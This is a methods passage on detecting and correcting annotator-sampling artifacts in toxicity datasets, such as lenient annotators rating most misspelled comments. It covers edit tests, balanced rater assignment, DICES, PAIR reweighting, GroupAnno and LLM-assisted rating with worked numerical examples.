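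For an annotator-conditioned model, the researcher repeats the comparison under different descriptions of the annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues put a short line before each text, such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree", so it is easy to change one characteristic and leave the rest alone. Let $s(x, g)$ be the rating that the model predicts for comment $x$ and description $g$. If $x'$ is the comment with its spelling corrected, $h$ describes a Hindu annotator and $o$ an otherwise identical annotator of another religion, then

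$$D = \big[s(x,h) - s(x',h)\big] - \big[s(x,o) - s(x',o)\big].$$

Suppose the model predicts 1.6 for the misspelled comment and 2.1 for the corrected one when the annotator is Hindu, but 2.0 and 2.1 for other annotators. Then $D = -0.5 - (-0.1) = -0.4$, so the model associates Hindu annotators with milder ratings of misspelled text.

Repeating the test with other ages, races and levels of education would show whether $D$ depends on the rest of the profile. If $D$ is large only for the profile of one Hindu annotator in the training data, the model has probably learned that person's habits. Trying other small religions would show how much $D$ varies among groups with no suspected artifact.

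The feature that Maurer and colleagues flagged needs more than one such test because it includes Hindi words as well as misspellings. A Hindi word has no standard English spelling to restore, and translating it would change the text much more than correcting "ur" would.

### What else changes with the spelling

People sometimes misspell a word on purpose to get it past a moderation system, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, point out. Correcting the spelling then reveals an insult that the classifier couldn't read. Here are some invented scores:

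| Comment | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| ur such an id1ot | 45% |
| you're such an id1ot | 47% |
| you're such an idiot | 90% |

If we corrected the harmless misspelling and the disguised insult together, the classifier would seem to treat misspelled text as 45 points less toxic, although only two of those points come from ordinary misspelling. Correcting harmless words first and reporting disguised insults separately avoids this error.

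Spelling also affects how a reader imagines the writer. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, showed people and language models pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "nvr" and "never", and asked how formal each tweet was, how careful its writer seemed and how old the writer might be. The models' ratings generally correlated strongly with people's. So correcting even one word can make the writer seem older or more careful, and a model may be responding to that.

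A language model asked only to fix typos might also standardise the dialect. In one example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as the continuation of a text in African American English. A fixed list of replacements, such as "nvr" to "never", is more predictable.

If the edits require a language model, Reber and colleagues suggest rewriting twice. The model corrects the spelling, then puts misspellings back into the corrected version, and the researcher compares the two rewrites. Both contain changes the researcher didn't request, which should mostly cancel out, but only if the model makes similar ones when correcting the spelling and when adding misspellings. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is asked to change, so the researcher would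 need to check that the second rewrite contains misspellings.

Human ratings of both versions are a useful baseline. If randomly assigned people also rate the misspelled version half a point lower, a model that does the same is predicting their reactions correctly.

### Why reliance doesn't reveal its origin

If the edit test is positive but people don't share the model's reaction, the cause may be mismatched raters, but it may also be an unusual set of comments or, as noted earlier, something the model learned before fine-tuning.

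Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, show how to separate some of these causes. They took two models with different pretraining and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds per combination. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as reacting to how a question is framed, models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) likewise found that social biases emerge early in pretraining and then level off.

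A researcher should therefore also test the model as it was before fine-tuning, by prompting it to rate the edited pairs. If that model already shows the link, the toxicity ratings didn't create it. If it doesn't, the ratings may have created the link, but fine-tuning can also bring out a tendency that prompting failed to reveal.

Dialect can further complicate the test. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. A model might therefore score dialect spellings too high because of prejudice and other misspellings too low because of lenient raters. Correcting spelling could then have an average effect close to zero, even though the model has both faults.

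### Retraining without the mismatch

The most direct way to find the origin of the link is to train the model twice on the same items, once with the original ratings and once with ratings that don't have the mismatch, and run the same edit test on both versions. If $D$ is −0.4 with the original ratings and −0.05 with the balanced ones, the mismatch explains most of the link. If $D$ is −0.4 both times, something else causes the link.

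In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used a similar design to study the effect of the questionnaire. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a rating task, collected three ratings of the same 3,000 tweets under each version, and trained BERT separately on each set of ratings with ten random seeds. One version put the questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, and its raters called fewer tweets offensive (52%, against 54–59% elsewhere). Predictions from models trained on these ratings agreed less with the other models' predictions (0.68–0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the other models' predictions agreed with one another (0.86–0.90). Differences in how people rated the same tweets therefore seem to have affected what the models learned.

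Kern and colleagues' models didn't score higher on test ratings collected in the same way as their training ratings. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model relies on the feature, and the edit test is much better.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) used simulated ratings to change the mix of raters while keeping the tweets the same. In one version, half of each tweet's 12 ratings came from people less inclined to see offence, and in another, three quarters did. The models' F1 scores for offensive language hardly differed, although their predicted probabilities became less accurate. Every tweet within a version had the same mix, so this design tests the effect of an unrepresentative pool of raters. A test for an annotator-sampling artifact would need one version in which the mix differs between misspelled and ordinary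 comments, and another in which it is the same for both.

Both versions should have the same number of ratings per item. Otherwise, the amount of data could explain the result. It is better to have new Hindu annotators rate the same comments, each receiving a random selection of standard and non-standard text, than to delete the original Hindu annotators' ratings of non-standard text. Deletion would leave the model with no examples of Hindu annotators rating such text.

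Such ratings would be fairly cheap. If 24 Hindu annotators each rated ten comments rich in X tokens and 16 ordinary ones, they would supply 624 ratings. That is enough for six separate replacement sets, since the earlier example assumed that the original Hindu annotators gave 20 ratings of X-rich comments and 60 of ordinary ones. At Kennedy and colleagues' rate of $7 per 26 comments, the ratings would cost $168. Having 24 other people rate comments too, to check whether newer ratings differ for some unrelated reason, would cost another $168. Finding the annotators would be harder. If Hindus were as rare as in the public corpus, a researcher who didn't ask about religion when recruiting would need about 5,200 people to find 24 Hindus.

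The replacement sets matter because random seeds account for only some of the chance variation in the results. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 between training runs, ten runs on each version give a standard error of $0.1 \times \sqrt{2/10} = 0.045$ for the difference. But if all ten balanced runs used the same few new annotators, one unusual annotator could affect every run.

### Testing on people the model hasn't seen

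An ordinary test set contains new comments but the same annotators, so it can reward a model for learning a false pattern. In the earlier example of a group with two lenient members, the group called 16% of its feature-rich comments hateful, but the expected rate would have been 30% if all six members had rated the same number of them. The table compares the average squared error (lower is better) of a model that predicts 16% for the group with that of a model that predicts 30%.

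| Source of the test ratings | Predicts 16% | Predicts 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, in the same proportions | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| New members of the group, assigned at random | 0.230 | 0.210 |

A model that learned the false pattern predicts the familiar annotators' labels better than a model that didn't, but predicts new annotators' labels worse. Maurer and colleagues similarly warn that a model can work well for one apparently representative sample of annotators and badly for another.

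Orlikowski and colleagues trained each model 30 times with different seeds and tested it on both new annotators and annotators seen in training. If annotator descriptions help only with annotators seen in training, the model has probably learned about individuals. But the test on new annotators could reuse texts from the training data.

A test for a sampling artifact should ideally hold out both annotators and texts, so that the model can't rely on having seen other ratings of the same comment. But with a fifth of each held out, only about 4% of the ratings can be used for testing and 64% for training, and the rest go unused. Of the 20 ratings that Hindu annotators are assumed to have given to text rich in X tokens, fewer than one on average would be in the test set.

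Holding out existing annotators also fails if the mismatch is systematic, as when younger workers rate most of the slang. The held-out workers would show the same pattern, so a model that had learned it would still score well. The researcher therefore has to test the model on ratings from people who were assigned comments at random, such as some of the newly recruited annotators, and keep those ratings out of training.

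The results should be broken down by group and by kind of comment, because an overall score can look the same whoever did the rating. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of AI answers. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual items but produced identical rankings of the AI models.

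## Preventing the mismatch and correcting existing data

Dataset builders control which annotators rate which items, so they can prevent uneven assignment even though they can't make all annotators equally strict.

### Choosing who rates what

Simple random assignment breaks any systematic link between annotators and comments, so younger workers, for example, can't choose to rate most of the comments containing slang. It costs nothing extra, but it leaves chance mismatches. Suppose 10% of comments are misspelled, each annotator rates 20 comments at random, and annotators' baseline ratings have a standard deviation of half a point. Some annotators will get no misspelled comments and others will get five. These mismatches typically shift the difference between the average ratings of misspelled and ordinary comments by only about 0.01 points with 1,000 annotators, but by about 0.15 points within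 a group of six.

Dataset builders can remove this error by giving every annotator two misspelled comments and 18 ordinary ones. A lenient annotator then lowers both averages equally, so leniency cancels out of the comparison. This also prevents the false group difference described earlier, where two lenient members received most of their group's misspelled comments. This assignment needs no extra ratings and no questions about annotators' age or religion.

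Balancing requires builders to choose the features in advance, and they can balance only a few. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus balanced predicted hatefulness, which did not balance spelling. Annotators who quit early can also undo the balance. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments, but fewer took part in the tasks later in the sequence. The paper suggests randomising the task order, and randomising also works for comments within a batch.

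Comparing groups also requires enough raters from every group for each item. Davani and colleagues required 24 raters per text, three from each region, which comes to at least 109,296 ratings for their 4,554 texts. They set quotas for age and gender for each region's whole pool of annotators, not for each text. At least 15% of a region's annotators had to be 50 or older. If exactly 15% were, and three were chosen at random for each text, about 61% of texts would have no rater that old from that region.

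The table below compares what the designs cost in one case. A builder has 1,000 comments and wants at least three ratings of each from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and at least three from other people. Each person rates 26 comments for $7, the rate Kennedy and colleagues paid, except in the last row, where everyone rates all 1,000.

| Design | Ratings per comment | Total ratings | Group members who take part | Pay |
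|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment (meets the target for 95% of comments) | 124 | 124,000 | about 240 | $33,400 |
| Three raters from the group and three others | 6 | 6,000 | about 115 | $1,600 |
| 24 group members and 24 others rate everything | 48 | 48,000 | 24 | $12,900 |

Choosing raters by group cuts the number of ratings by 95%. The dataset builder might have to screen 2,300 people to find 115 group members, but a screening question costs much less than a batch of ratings.

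A cheaper option is to add raters only where groups are likely to disagree. Maurer and colleagues suggest, for example, having many women of different backgrounds rate comments that contain slurs against women. But if the extra women rate only those comments, this creates a new mismatch, because women then supply a larger share of the ratings on those comments than on others. The extra raters should therefore rate some ordinary comments too, and the dataset should label the extra ratings.

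The text of an item, rather than its first few ratings, should determine whether it gets more raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) infers that CivilComments used four raters per comment and added more when they disagreed. Under that rule, a comment that 30% of people find toxic has a 24% chance of getting four "not toxic" ratings and no further check. A nasty comment could also go unchecked if its first four raters were all lenient.

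### When everyone rates everything

If every annotator rates every item, the raters' average baseline is the same for all items, so the artifact term in the earlier equation is exactly zero. The best-known example of this design is DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. In the smaller one, DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, which gives 43,050 rows of ratings. Excluding 19 people for poor work left 104 raters and 36,400 rows.

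The target was 120 raters, ten in each of 12 combinations of age group and race. The final pool was less even, with 49 people from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

The exclusions show a further advantage of the design. The researchers removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, which by their counts excluded 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. In a sparse dataset, such uneven exclusions could change the mix of raters more on some items than on others. In DICES-350 they changed the mix in the same way on every conversation, so they could make the pool less representative but couldn't create a mismatch.

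This design takes a lot of rater time. At the median of 120 seconds per conversation, rating all 350 would take one person nearly 12 hours and the whole pool about 1,400 hours. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that the number of conversations is small, which makes an item-sampling artifact more likely. The design also doesn't solve the problem of small rater groups. DICES-350 has 13 multiracial raters, and if a few of them react unusually to one kind of text, the whole group will still appear to react that way.

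In the larger version, DICES-990, 173 raters in India and the United States each rated only some of the 990 conversations, but each conversation still received 60 to 70 ratings.

Full crossing makes more sense for a test set than for training data, which needs many different texts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, comparing two AI models with as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than using more items with fewer ratings each.

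### What to record

Most published descriptions of rating projects leave out details a reader would need to look for a mismatch. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing. The papers reported recruitment information for about 90% of the tasks and the number of items for 86%, but the guidelines for only 34%, annotators' language proficiency for 24% and their training for 19%. These rates may overstate how often papers report these details, because the researchers searched for papers that emphasised human annotation.

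Their recommended minimum includes the number of annotators per item but not which annotators rated which items. A dataset could meet it in full and still hide an artifact. The same applies to a summary of the whole pool, such as the annotator-demographics field in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). A builder should also keep:

- **An anonymous identifier for each annotator**, which stays the same if the person comes back for another batch.
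- **A batch identifier and the assignment rule**, including any rule for adding raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* had to guess the rule for CivilComments, and the guess didn't fully fit. Among comments with five or six raters, 70% had exactly one "toxic" vote, but a simulation of the guessed rule gave only 21%.
- **The position of each item and the time of each rating**, so that others can check for fatigue and for people who stopped early. DICES-350 records how long each rating took and when the person gave it.
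- **How and when recruitment took place**, with the quotas, the screening questions and the number of people who started but didn't finish.
- **Every exclusion and its reason**, ideally with the excluded ratings still in the file and marked, so that others can undo the filter.

Batch identifiers have uses besides finding artifacts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates repeated rating projects by redrawing items and raters within each batch, which requires knowing what the batches were.

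### Reweighting an unrepresentative pool

Anyone working with existing data has to correct the ratings after the fact. Survey researchers do this with weights. If young people make up 10% of a sample but 20% of the population, each young person's answer counts double. Eckman and colleagues adapted the idea to training data in an algorithm called PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication), which has three steps:

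1. Divide the annotators into groups. Give each group $s$ the weight $w_s = P_s / S_s$, where $P_s$ is its share of the population and $S_s$ its share of the annotators.
2. Multiply all the weights by a constant so that they are close to whole numbers.
3. Round them, and include each rating that many times in the training data.

In the paper's worked example, the population is half type A and half type B, but two thirds of the annotators are type A. Each tweet has six ratings from type A and three from type B. The weights are $0.5/0.667 = 0.75$ for A and $0.5/0.333 = 1.5$ for B. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so every B rating appears twice and each tweet ends up with six ratings of each type.

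To test this, Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 tweets with 12 real ratings each and simulated new raters. If a share $p$ of the real raters had called a tweet offensive, a simulated type A rater called it offensive with probability $p - \beta$ and a type B rater with probability $p + \beta$, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. They varied $\beta$ from 5 to 30 percentage points and trained RoBERTa on each version of the data with five random seeds.

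In a pool with two A raters for every B rater, the share of "offensive" labels should be too low by roughly $\beta/3$. With three A raters for every B rater, it should be too low by roughly $\beta/2$, or 15 percentage points at the largest $\beta$. Consistent with these estimates, the error in the model's probabilities grew with $\beta$ in the skewed pools, but after PAIR it stayed close to that of a model trained on a representative pool. F1 did not reveal the problem because it is calculated from the model's yes-or-no predictions, not its confidence.

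For hate speech, which made up only 17% of the labels, the results were unstable. For $\beta$ between 10 and 20 points, the representative pool gave less accurate probabilities than the others. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation, and the design probably matters a lot. Suppose none of the real raters called a tweet hateful. The probability that a type A rater calls it hateful can't go below zero, while type B raters call it hateful with probability $\beta$, so a representative pool does so $\beta/2$ of the time. But the researchers compared the model's prediction with the original share, which is zero. A pool with too few type B raters comes closer to zero, so it scores better even though it is less representative. When the researchers kept only tweets that had divided the real raters fairly evenly, where these limits don't apply,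 PAIR seemed to help with hate speech too.

### Why weights for the whole pool miss the artifact

PAIR corrects the make-up of the whole pool, whereas an annotator-sampling artifact comes from differences in who rated each item.

In the earlier example, a lenient group supplied 5% of the ratings on ordinary items and 30% on feature-rich items, which made the feature look five points less hateful. With equal numbers of ratings of each kind, the group supplied 17.5% overall. If it also makes up 17.5% of the annotators and of the population, every PAIR weight is 1 and the false effect remains untouched. To remove it, we have to calculate the weights separately for each kind of item:

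| | Ordinary items | Feature-rich items |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient group's share of ratings | 5% | 30% |
| "Hateful" ratings before weighting | 39% | 34% |
| Weight for the lenient group | 3.50 | 0.58 |
| Weight for everyone else | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| **"Hateful" ratings after weighting** | **36.5%** | **36.5%** |

Unequal weights cost precision. A standard measure of the loss, which *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) explains, is the effective sample size:

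$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

The 1,000 ratings of ordinary items are now worth about 750, and the 1,000 ratings of feature-rich items are worth about 930. The loss is acceptable, but the formula doesn't account for how many people supplied the ratings.

These weights correct the average for each kind of item but not the label of each comment. Correcting each label would take a separate set of weights for every comment, which is seldom possible. With five random raters per comment, about 38% of comments would have no raters from a group of this size, so calculating the group's weight would require dividing by zero. Survey weighting has the same limit. It assumes that every member of the population had some chance of selection, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) explains.

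A method called *raking* partly avoids the problem by matching one characteristic at a time, such as age and then gender, so that not every combination needs a rater. But it still needs a reasonable number of people. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), raking failed to match its targets in 13.5% of samples of 50 people and in about 1% of samples of 100. A comment with five raters has far fewer people than either sample size.

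Weights can also magnify the quirks of a few people. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but supplied only 2% of the ratings on misspelled comments, all from two people. Their ratings get a weight of 5, which also multiplies any error from those two being unusually strict or lenient. The danger is greater for a model that is given each rater's group. If the 20 ratings that Hindu annotators were assumed to have given to text rich in X tokens each appeared five times in the training data, the model would train on 100 examples of the false link instead of 20.

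PAIR is well suited to data where the mix of raters is wrong in the same way for every item, as in the design with three group members and three others per comment. The group makes up 5% of the population but supplies half the ratings, so weighting its members' ratings by 0.1 and everyone else's by 1.9 corrects every comment.

### Modelling the raters or limiting the feature

Another approach is to estimate each annotator's standards while working out the labels. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method of this kind, GroupAnno. It gives each annotator one probability of recognising a toxic comment and another of recognising a harmless one. Both depend partly on the annotator's demographic groups, which helps when that person has rated few comments. The algorithm estimates how likely each comment is to be toxic, uses these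 estimates to update the annotators' probabilities and the classifier, and repeats.

On Wikipedia comments, a classifier trained this way reached 96.2% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a similar method without the groups and 79.1% for majority voting. The groups therefore improved accuracy only slightly. The majority-vote figure is suspiciously low. Only 12–17% of the ratings were "toxic", so unless the test set was unusual, a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would probably have scored higher.

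GroupAnno can correct for the bias that arises when lenient annotators rate most of the misspelled comments. But like Rasch severity, its estimates for each annotator don't depend on what the comment contains, so it can't represent someone who is lenient only about slang. It also assumes that each comment has one true label and that groups differ because they are biased, so it would treat a real disagreement as error.

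Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, act on the classifier instead. They estimate how much a feature really changes the label, $\tau$, and then push the model $f$ towards that value. One version adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\big[f(\text{text with feature}) - f(\text{text without}) - \tau\big]^2.$$

Their experiments used a variant that adds edited copies of the training texts, with labels adjusted to match $\tau$. In one test they sampled CivilComments so that the word "kill" correlated with toxicity even more strongly than usual. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "kill" rose from 5.8% to 10.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 79.7%. Setting $\tau$ to zero raised accuracy on those harmless comments to 11.6% but lowered overall accuracy to 78.9%. As with UNMASK's retraining, completely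 removing a feature's influence can discard useful evidence.

An annotator-sampling artifact can bias the estimate of $\tau$. Bansal and Sharma estimate $\tau$ from the dataset's own labels, adjusting for the rest of the text but not for who rated the comment. In the example with the lenient group, the estimate would be minus five points even with no estimation error, and the method would teach the model the false effect. Bansal and Sharma recognise that the labels may themselves be confounded and leave this for future work. A researcher could instead measure $\tau$ by having randomly assigned people rate a few hundred comments with and without the feature. For a model that is given each rater's group, a similar penalty could keep $D$, the group difference from the edit test, close to the value found in new ratings. Neither idea seems to have been tried on this problem.

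### Filling the gaps with model ratings

Filling the empty cells by asking a language model to answer as a member of the missing group is risky. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) shows why and offers a better use for model ratings. The method has a model rate every text, then collects a small number of human ratings and uses them to correct the model's errors. It samples more human ratings from the groups it predicts the model represents worst. To keep this from skewing the estimates, it gives more weight to human ratings that were less likely to be sampled.

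They tested it on 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, with a budget of 200 human ratings per trial. The table shows how far each age group's estimated average was from the actual one, in percentage points.

| Method | People aged 50 and over | Average of three age groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, three kinds of prompt | 24.5–28.4 | 14.2–20.1 |
| GPT-5.2 with human ratings, sampled evenly | 5.6 | 3.9 |
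| GPT-5.2 with human ratings, aimed at hard groups | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from having human ratings at all. Targeting them at hard groups helped the oldest group slightly but made the average worse. Telling the model to answer as a person of a given age gave the worst result for people over 50.

The method estimates group averages, not labels for individual comments, so it can't correct a training set directly. It also takes a group's average over whichever texts its members rated, so if older people had received milder comments, the method would reproduce that difference.

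### When to drop ratings or collect new ones

Dropping ratings works well when the aim is to measure an effect and the data are plentiful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI-written notes that add context to posts on X, keeps only ratings from people who rated all the notes on a post. Every note on a post then has the same raters, but only 663 of the 1,597 posts remain. In a toxicity dataset, the equivalent is keeping only annotators who rated both misspelled and ordinary comments, then comparing each person's average ratings for the two types. If 5% of comments are misspelled and everyone rates 20 comments, about 64% of annotators would qualify.

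Dropping ratings is harder to justify for training data. Deleting 263 of the lenient group's 300 ratings on feature-rich items would cut the group's share of those ratings to 5% and remove the false effect, but weighting the ratings does the same without discarding any. Deleting ratings is reasonable when the annotator answered impossibly fast or the rating is clearly a data error.

New ratings are a better choice than weighting when few or no members of a group rated the relevant items. They are necessary when only one group rated a type of text, such as when only people from one region rated comments in that region's dialect, because weighting cannot then separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the texts.

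A team that cannot afford new ratings can train an annotator-conditioned model on all the ratings in Measuring Hate Speech and leave religion out of the model's inputs. The model could still identify a few annotators from their other characteristics, but nobody could ask it how Hindus react to slang and get an answer based on six or seven people.
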